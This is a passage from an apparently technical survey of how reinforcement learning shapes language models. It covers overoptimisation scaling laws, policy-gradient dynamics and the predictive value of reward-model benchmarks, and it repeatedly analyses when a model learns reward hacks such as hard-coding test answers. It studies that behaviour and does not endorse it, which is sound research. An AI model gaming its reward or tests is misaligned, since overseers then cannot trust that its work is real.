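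### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of both methods come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the outputs get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

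The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fitted these formulas:

- best-of-N: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to N = 60,000. However, it predicted only the average quality of outputs, and the strategy behind a decline cannot be identified from the curves. The researchers also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the quantity that training raises.

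Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. It is therefore risky to match a best-of-N sample to a training run by KL divergence alone.

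*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about equally well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) account for the amount of preference data as well as the KL budget. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the budget exceeds what the data can support, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the dependence on data with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, sampling 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For their smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of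 the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, but the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Best-of-N and reweighting by the exponential formula gave nearly the same fits. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, so it tests the formula's idealised endpoint but not whether real training reaches it.

### Early stopping and missing penalties

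Many recipes have dropped the KL penalty, which makes β zero. The formula then puts all the probability on the highest-reward outputs, but does not determine how to divide it among ties. In the coding example with the busy server, the model would always hard-code. A run of a few hundred steps may stop long before reaching that point.

Stopping early can have much the same effect as a penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to training settings, and set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. If the result holds more widely, a run without a penalty may end near the optimum for some positive β, but the forecaster has to know which β. In the example, the optima for β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 have KL divergences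 of 0.16, 1.4 and 3.9 from the starting policy, and the forecaster cannot tell from the scores how far a given run will go.

A penalty also does not always keep the policy near its starting point. PPO, the training algorithm in the 2022 experiments, implicitly penalises distance from a recent version of the policy, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses an explicit penalty of this type. Suppose that training reaches the optimum for a given β, makes the result the new reference policy, and repeats. After k rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/k, so a strong penalty applied over many rounds can allow the same outcome as a very weak one applied once. With β = 0.5 in the coding example, partial solutions are the most likely output after the first round, full solutions from the second, and hard-coding from the thirtieth.

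The formula also optimises the policy for each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a trick it learns on one problem may spread to others. A real run can directly reinforce hard-coding only when it appears among the few outputs sampled for a prompt, even if the formula gives it a probability of 88% in the final policy.

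## Theory: why a lower-scoring strategy can win along the way

Most training runs stop long before the policy reaches the optimum for its reward, so a forecast also has to predict how the policy changes during training. In the coding example, hard-coding scores slightly higher than full solutions, but the first updates strengthen full solutions far more because the policy starts out producing them much more often. How long full solutions stay ahead depends on the update rule, which outputs the policy happens to sample, and the length of the run.

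### Probability times advantage

The simplest model of training treats the policy as a choice among a fixed list of options. Option i has a log-score sᵢ, and the policy picks it with probability pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Σ exp(sⱼ), a formula known as softmax. The average reward is R = Σ pⱼrⱼ. Raising sᵢ by a tiny amount δ raises pᵢ by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δ and lowers every other pⱼ by pᵢpⱼδ, so the average reward changes by pᵢ(rᵢ − R)δ. Gradient ascent moves each log-score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. The log-score of option i therefore grows at the rate

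pᵢ × (rᵢ − R),

which is its probability times its advantage.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, apply the same rule to whole strategies. They treat the policy as a mixture of strategies that do not themselves change, so that training alters only how often each one appears. In the coding example, the average reward is 0.50 and the first push on each log-score is as follows:

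| Strategy | Probability | Advantage | First push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.20 | +0.45 | +0.090 |
| Partial solution | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard-coded test answers | 0.01 | +0.50 | +0.005 |
| Empty answer | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.095 |

Hard-coding has the largest advantage, but full solutions get a push 18 times as strong.

The gap then widens. If one unit of time is one update at a learning rate of 1, and each strategy's average reward stays fixed, full solutions overtake partial ones after about 7 units and make up 90% of outputs after about 25. By then hard-coding, which still has the highest reward, has fallen from 1% of outputs to 0.4%, and it keeps falling to about 5 in a million.

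Hard-coding's share falls because the few remaining partial and empty answers keep the average reward slightly below 0.95. Full solutions therefore have a tiny positive advantage, which the rule multiplies by a probability close to 1. Hard-coding has a larger advantage, about 0.05, but the rule multiplies it by a probability close to zero. Hard-coding starts to gain only when the partial and empty answers have become extremely rare. It overtakes full solutions after about 5 million units, and then climbs from 10% of outputs to 90% in only about 270 units. For almost the whole run, an observer would have seen that hard-coding was rare and either still declining or barely starting to recover.

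Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this effect self-trapping. In their example, three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Ordinary gradient ascent first moves towards the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. With the same rewards and starting probabilities, a modified rule that gives less weight to outputs with negative advantages, especially rare ones, escaped far faster. They proved that the modified rule works when every option has its own log-score, but found a counterexample in which options share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

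Earlier work found that the best option can fall behind a worse one for a long time. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes a "gravity well" in which a worse action gets the larger update and the best action may even become less likely. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, at a learning rate of 0.4, the average reward after t updates is within 5/(t c²) of the maximum, where c is the lowest probability that the best option has had so far. If c is 5 in a million, as it is for hard-coding, this bound takes about 8 trillion updates to fall to 0.025. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows that convergence can take exponentially long in tasks with many successive decisions. These results support forecasts of which option will eventually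 win, but they give almost no help in forecasting when.

Whether a language model resembles a mixture of fixed strategies is an empirical question. Barzdukas and colleagues trained one that does. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with roughly equal probability. On questions with the label A, Alice answered correctly and Bob refused. They then used reinforcement learning on those questions, rewarding only correct answers, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on them rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly selected a strategy the model already had. But the researchers had trained both strategies into the model themselves, and they caution that natural cases may look quite different.

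### What the policy happens to sample

The calculation above uses exact averages over everything the policy might write, but a real run uses only a sample of outputs. If a strategy has probability p, a group of G outputs contains at least one example of it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses this formula to explain why models seldom learn from rare successes, and notes that the result is close to Gp when p is tiny. A hard-coded program with a starting probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of 8 and 47% of groups of 64.

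Sampling leaves the average push roughly unchanged but makes it vary much more from group to group. Most groups of 8 contain no hard-coded program, so they do not reinforce the strategy. When one appears, it makes up an eighth of the group instead of a hundredth and gets a correspondingly strong push.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group changes the policy while missing a rare strategy. They assumed a reward with two values, success and failure. If the policy succeeds with probability μ, and the rare successful strategy accounts for τ of that, the chance is

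(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

for a group of N outputs. The first term is the chance of missing the rare strategy. The other two remove groups in which every output succeeds or every output fails, since these produce no update.

In the coding example, with a reward of 1 for passing every test, 0 otherwise, and no time-outs, μ is 0.21 and τ is 0.01. The chance that a group produces an update but contains no hard-coding is 32% for groups of 2, 77% for groups of 8, 83% for groups of 16 and 53% for groups of 64. The chance is lower at the extremes because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare strategy. Many real recipes use group sizes in between, where training most often strengthens the common strategies without sampling the rare one.

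A strategy that is not sampled can lose probability when others gain it, because the probabilities must add up to one. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them. In their language-model runs, increasing the group size from 2 to 8 raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, as one would expect if training had made rare correct solutions less likely. Rare hacks that earn the same reward should be vulnerable to the same loss, although the study did not include any.

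### Faithful work against hacking

In 2026, Geodesic, a research group interested in how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, published a toy model that combines both effects. The policy can attempt a task faithfully, hack it or fail. Faithful attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 because the policy can solve only 80% of the tasks, while hacking always works and earns 1.

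In this model, with exact averages, a policy that starts out equally likely to work faithfully and to hack moves towards hacking. If hacking starts out rare enough, the policy learns faithful work first, because the push on each strategy depends on its probability times its advantage. When nearly all outputs fail, the average reward is close to 0, so the first push on faithful work is stronger if it is more than 1.25 times as common as hacking. As faithful work becomes more common, the average reward rises towards 0.8 and the advantage of faithful work shrinks towards zero. Hacking still has an advantage of about 0.2, so even after a favourable start, the policy turns towards hacking with enough further training.

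Geodesic then replaced the exact averages with small groups and a high learning rate. Runs from the same start ended in very different places, depending on what the policy sampled in the first few steps. Starts that had led to faithful work with exact averages sometimes produced an early hack, which made further hacks more likely and led the run to hacking. Larger groups and smaller updates kept the runs closer together. For some starts, then, a forecaster can give at most a probability of hacking by a given step.

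This is a rich-get-richer effect, in which strategies that the policy samples more often receive more reinforcement and become more common still. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, under exact gradients, the more common strategy keeps extending its initial lead even when the rewards are equal. Geodesic describes its models as aids to intuition, not proof that language models behave this way. Its models include one task and three actions, and a different formula for the policy might change the dynamics.

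### Errors that matter and errors that do not

A team can use the same rule to judge which of a grader's mistakes matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a true reward with training on a proxy that misjudges some outputs. Its simplified theory covers a single prompt, uses exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and assumes a linear softmax policy, in which each output has a fixed list of numerical features and its log-score is a weighted sum of them.

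If outputs share no features, each one's log-score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If they do share features, reinforcing one output also raises the log-scores of similar outputs and lowers those of outputs with opposing features. A trick's log-score can therefore rise or fall when other outputs are reinforced, regardless of the trick's own score.

Shang and colleagues found that reward errors usually do little harm when they affect outputs that score below the starting policy's average. Under exact gradients the average reward never falls, so an output that starts below it has a negative advantage for the whole run. Such an output can still become more likely if it closely resembles outputs that score well. In the coding example the average is 0.50, so if the grader gave empty answers 0.2 instead of 0, training would still make them less likely, but more slowly.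 If an error raised their score to 0.7, training would initially reinforce them.

Errors on improbable outputs also matter little, for a limited time. Let Z be the set of misjudged outputs, Δ the largest error among them, B the length of the longest feature list when treated as a vector, and T the length of training. Shang and colleagues proved that if the starting policy's probability of Z is at most

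2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

then the policies that result from the true and the proxy reward differ by at most ε at every moment up to T. The difference here is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. The result is stronger than the remark that training cannot reinforce what it never samples, because exact gradients take every output into account.

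However, the condition tightens very quickly as the run length T grows. With B and Δ equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, the starting probability of the misjudged outputs can be at most about one in a million if T is 1, and 4 in 100 billion if T is 2. In the coding example, full solutions take about 8.5 units of time to reach half of the outputs, and the limit for a run of that length is about 2 in 10³⁹. The theorem therefore can't be used to certify that a real hack is rare enough to ignore. It is also very conservative, since hard-coding in that example starts at 1% and stays near or below that level for millions of units of time.

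A common output with a middling reward can do more damage. Shang and colleagues considered a policy that initially is likely to produce such an output and very unlikely to produce the best one. The middling output's log-score grows much faster, so the best output loses probability until the policy almost always produces the middling one. The updates then become tiny. If q is the starting probability of the best output, the time needed to reach nearly the maximum reward grows at least as fast as q^(−14/13). If the grader wrongly gives the middling output the lowest reward, the time grows no faster than 1/q. The delay can be arbitrarily long if q is small enough.

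In their numerical example, the best output earns a reward of 1, the middling output 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrates on the middling output and stalls there, and the stall lasts longer when the best output starts out rarer. If the middling output's reward is changed to −1, the policy moves directly to the best output. The proof assumes a rather extreme start, with the middling output already at a probability of at least 88%, so it does not show that every partial solution causes a stall. The stall is longer and may be permanent if the middling and best outputs have opposing features, but there may be no stall if their features are similar.

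The "best" output in this theorem is the one that earns the highest reward in training, which may be a hack. Honest work with a slightly lower reward can then delay learning of the hack, just as full solutions delay hard-coding in the coding example. A mediocre trick can also delay learning of honest work, even when the honest work scores higher and the grader ranks the two correctly.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction that an output satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if it satisfied both. The same outputs scored highest under each version, so a forecast based only on the top-scoring outputs would be the same for both. But when one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing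 reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues also used the theory to design new accuracy measures for reward models.

With some pairs of instructions of unequal difficulty, the model learned both quickly under partial credit but failed under the all-or-nothing reward, so the result is not a general argument against partial credit. Starting frequencies improve the forecast but are not enough to determine it, even in a task with two instructions.

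### Stages from simple to complex policies

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer a different reason why a lower-scoring policy may come first: it is simpler. They measure a policy's performance by its regret, the gap between its average reward and the best achievable, and its complexity by the local learning coefficient, which is low when a large region of nearby parameter settings performs almost as well.

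Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over many parameter settings and revises it after every trajectory. After n trajectories, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ log n,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. The first term grows faster than the second, so performance matters more as experience accumulates. A complex policy with lower regret overtakes a simple one at the value of n for which n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. If the complex policy's λ is higher by 10, for example, a regret advantage of 0.5 brings the switch after about 90 trajectories, and an advantage of 0.05 after about 1,460. A better policy may lose for a while simply because it is not yet better by enough to justify its complexity.

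Elliott and colleagues looked for such stages in a neural network that moves a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. In typical runs, the network first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It later learned to head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. It stayed at each stage for a long time and then changed quickly. In 25 runs with one group of settings, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

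Someone who scored these three policies before training would correctly rank going straight to the cheese first. But a run that stopped during the middle stage would have produced a mouse that heads for the corner. The stages also depend on the settings. Some runs skipped the middle stage, and when the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse had no reason to learn anything except heading for the corner.

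Applying this to language models takes some care, because the mathematical link between the Bayesian learner and ordinary gradient training is still an open problem, and the experiment used a small network that started from random behaviour. A language model starts with many skills and habits, which make some complex strategies common from the beginning. The leading terms of the theory leave out the learner's initial beliefs, so they are little help in predicting the effect of such a start. Scores on candidate outputs also don't show which strategy is simpler for the network. Hard-coding three answers, for example, could have a high λ even if it looks simple to a programmer.

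### Rare hacks and the length of training

The theory seems to support incompatible forecasts. According to Shang and colleagues, an error on a sufficiently unlikely output has almost no effect. According to Barzdukas and colleagues, every strategy whose average reward is below the highest eventually disappears, so a hack with the highest average reward will win however rare it was at the start.

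Both results are true because they concern different lengths of training. Shang and colleagues fix the length and ask how rare the output must be, while Barzdukas and colleagues fix the starting frequencies and let training continue indefinitely. Any given hack hardly matters for some period of training, so a forecast that it will not be learned is a claim that the run will end within that period.

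How long the period lasts depends heavily on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that one alternative, natural gradient ascent, leads to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. Under that rule each log-score grows at a rate equal to its advantage, without the factor of probability, so being rare no longer slows a strategy's growth. The table gives the time at which hard-coding overtakes full solutions in the coding example, with empty answers making up the difference when hard-coding starts out rarer:

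| Starting frequency of hard-coding | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.3 million | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.7 billion | 106 |
| 1 in a million | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 244 |

Making the hack ten times rarer multiplies the wait by more than a thousand under the ordinary gradient, but adds only 46 units under the natural gradient. Natural gradient ascent also passes through exactly the policies that the KL-penalty formula gives, with β equal to 1 divided by the elapsed time. Hard-coding therefore takes over at time 60 for the same reason it did when β fell below about 0.017.

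Real recipes match neither column. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards is one reason to distrust the very long waits. If fifteen outputs score 0.95 and one that uses the trick scores 1.00, the division gives that output as large an advantage as a lone success among fifteen failures. Once such a group occurs, even a small difference in reward can push the model strongly toward the trick. The runs by Deng and colleagues also showed a less regular relation between starting frequency and onset than either column does.

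Training on many prompts can also shorten the wait, because a strategy that works on every prompt can gain from all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to compare ordinary behaviours that earn high reward with reasoning that deliberately seeks reward. Reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The diversity needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity. A forecast made from a single prompt would miss this effect.

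## Correlation studies: scores on sampled answers against trained models

Theory does not establish how well scores on candidate outputs predict the result of real training. The largest body of evidence comes from benchmarks for reward models. Each benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with better and worse answers. Researchers score the answers with many reward models and record each model's accuracy, which is how often it scores the better answer higher. They then use the same reward models to pick answers by best-of-N or to train policies, and check whether the more accurate ones gave better results. Because the candidates stay the same and the reward varies, these studies mainly test whether scores on candidates can help a team choose between rewards.

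### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are real user questions that had not appeared in earlier tests. In five domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Prompts in the sixth domain, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. This domain tests whether a reward model ranks every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the right ones.

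The team obtained the wrong answers in different ways. For factual questions, it used ordinary answers that contained errors, along with answers from models told to insert subtle mistakes. Reward models had more trouble with the ordinary errors, which suggests that testing a reward on deliberately inserted errors can make it look more accurate than it is. For instructions such as answering without the letter u, the team used a program to find answers that broke the rule. In mathematics, it treated the most common answer across several models as correct and then checked every example by hand. For general questions, it had a language model slightly alter the prompt, so that answers to the altered version missed the point of the original. Most current models handle the safety prompts acceptably, so the team also used instructions that bypass safeguards and models whose safeguards are weak. It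 did not search for answers that reward models overrate.

The best-of-N test covered 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Tulu 3 8B SFT is an open model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but not reinforcement learning. The reward models' benchmark scores and the average quality of their selected answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

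They also trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on the nine tests used to judge the results. The table groups the reward models by how they were made. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its values can only be compared with each other.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
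| Nine built on Tulu models, with prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three like these, but deliberately spoiled with reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score did predict poor training results. Among the nine reward models in the first row, however, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores made almost no difference after PPO. The PPO results are also each reward model's best across all checkpoints and several settings, so they leave out any later decline.

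Malik and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for PPO, and one could be misleading. Calculated from their results across the 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model. The rank correlation across all 17 is about zero, compared with 0.79 for best-of-16.

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. They were the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's answers, yet PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while every reward model in the first row improved it by at least 5.4. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. The mismatch between the Llama and Tulu models looks small, since both descend from the same base model. The three reward models judged the starting policy's answers well,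 so the problem probably arose as training changed the answers. Malik and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the high-scoring one directly.

RewardBench 2's link with best-of-N is also less certain on other material. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, found a rank correlation of 0.63 (p = 0.067) between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of answers picked by best-of-N. The correlation for its own scores was 0.70 (p = 0.036), but given these p-values, the data barely distinguish the two benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models account for individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track both best-of-N and PPO results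 more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Two earlier studies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, the first reward-model benchmark that researchers checked against human votes on trained models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The benchmark has 12 metrics in 12 domains. Seven domains use 16,038 human choices between two models' answers. The other five use 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and 32 sampled answers to each.

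The team then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different popular reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After 12,190 votes, four of the nine rated slightly below the original model. The best predictor of the ratings was how often the reward model preferred the same answer as humans, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest domains instead of its average. They suggest that a model in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain. Scores on the original RewardBench, the leading benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings.

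With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 by the standard formula. The researchers also singled out accuracy after comparing many metrics on the same nine models. The training method limits the result too. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. They used each reward model to select these pairs from 16 answers that the starting policy had written to each prompt. The policy never wrote new answers for the reward model to score during training, so it had no chance to discover a flaw in the reward model and be rewarded for exploiting it.

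Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did use PPO, without a KL penalty, as well as best-of-N. They made ten reward models by randomly reversing different shares of the preference labels in the training data. Each reward model in turn played the part of the true reward, and the other nine served as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured

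(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average true reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy trained on the proxy, and π* the policy trained on the true reward. A value of 0.8 means that the proxy delivered 80% of the improvement that the true reward would have given.

The Pearson correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still give different results. In best-of-N tests, the true score hardly fell as selection became stronger with one choice of true reward, but it dropped for nearly all proxies with another. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models with artificial errors, so they provide less evidence than 90 separate experiments would.

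Wen and colleagues also varied the candidate set. Accuracy on answers from the policy to be trained did not consistently predict results better than accuracy on answers from other models. The quality of the answers mattered more. Accuracy best predicted PPO results when the test compared top-ranked answers with middling ones, and best-of-N results when it compared middling answers with poor ones. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so how accurately the reward scores very good answers matters more. With a fixed number of answers to score, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts.

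Accuracy on one kind of prompt did not always predict results on that kind. On mathematics prompts, the rank correlation was 0.61 for best-of-N but 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts influence each other during PPO. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately, so its results don't reflect this influence.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than training results. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders the answers. Policy gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are, and only differences between answers the policy is likely to write have much effect. The researchers measure these differences by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in reward between two answers drawn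 at random from the policy.

When the variance is low, almost every advantage is close to zero, so the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance at the start. Making the variance a thousand times smaller therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof also shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly.

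In the coding example, suppose a new grader ranks the strategies correctly. It gives full solutions 0.52, partial solutions 0.50, hard-coding 0.49 and empty answers 0.48, and the rest of its range goes to outputs that the policy almost never writes. The policy's average reward is 0.50, so the first push on full solutions is 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. The original reward wrongly ranks hard-coding highest, but its first push on full solutions is 0.090, more than twenty times as strong. In a short run, the policy would therefore learn to write full solutions sooner under the faulty reward than under the correct one.

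The size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter for best-of-N. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method because it picks the best answer in every sample. For policy gradient, they proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, as long as the inaccurate model gives one good answer a clearly higher reward than all the others. This second proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for every possible answer.

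The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a policy-gradient method called RLOO that resembles GRPO. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixes of data, and made a sixth reward by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale. After one pass through the training prompts, the Pearson correlations with the increase in true reward were:

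| Measured before training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from other models | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative values are due in large part to the sixth reward, which is perfectly accurate by design but trained the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. More surprisingly, training on one of the proxies worked better in the first couple of passes than training on ArmoRM itself, even though they measured success with ArmoRM. In longer runs the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more the longer training lasts.

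Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. When the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge small gaps within a group, but it would also enlarge any noise in them, and it cannot help when all the scores are the same. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found nearly this situation in GRPO runs on science questions. An 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed bank of answers, but after 800 steps of training it gave almost identical rewards within every group examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards, and an outside evaluator rated the policy trained with it highest. The check covered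 only eight groups of four answers for each judge. A team can run the same check before training by sampling a few groups from the starting policy and looking at the spread of rewards, although the spread may disappear only later in training.

### Leaving out harmless errors

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues designed a "harm-aware" accuracy based on their theory that errors on answers scoring below the policy's average usually do little harm. It counts a test prompt as correct if every worse answer scores below either the better answer or the policy's average reward on that prompt. If the policy averages 0.5 and a reward model gives a bad answer 0.3 and a good one 0.2, ordinary accuracy records an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would push the bad answer down anyway. Training would also push down the good answer,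 but the metric does not account for this.

They trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, three times per pairing, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also led to better choices than picking the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. The results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used a different set of prompts, or had a GPT model judge the results.

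Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. A second version that gave more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. The theory implies that errors on improbable answers matter little, so this version should have worked better if those errors were the main reason accuracy predicts poorly. Shang and colleagues conclude that those errors probably were not the main reason, at least for these models and data, and that better evaluation may need more than adjustments to accuracy.

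*R-Align* (2026) reports much higher correlations from a different adjustment, for judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The accuracy of the judges' choices correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also checked the judges' reasons reached a correlation of 0.95 on one set of preference data. The judges' accuracies on those data were all between 73% and 76%, too similar to predict much about policy quality. A judge may choose the right answer because it is longer or better formatted, and a policy trained on its choices can learn to imitate those features.

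### Predicting from the starting policy's success rate

Other studies keep the reward fixed and vary the starting policy. They sample answers from each policy before training, grade them with the same kind of check that training will use, and try to predict how good the policy will become. Developers often make the same forecast informally when they apply reinforcement learning to whichever model scores best after supervised fine-tuning.

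Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, show that this choice can be wrong. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million GPU-hours. Repeating the same example solutions many times during fine-tuning raised a model's score but left it less able to improve afterwards. Models fine-tuned for eight passes over the examples scored higher than those fine-tuned for two, but were visibly worse after GRPO. Fine-tuning on only the shortest solutions had a similar effect.

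A better predictor was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Two policies with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k values. Suppose one policy always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem a quarter of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but their pass@64 values are 25% and almost 100%. GRPO can't teach the first policy anything, because all the outputs in every group get the same reward, but it can reinforce the second policy's correct answers on every problem.

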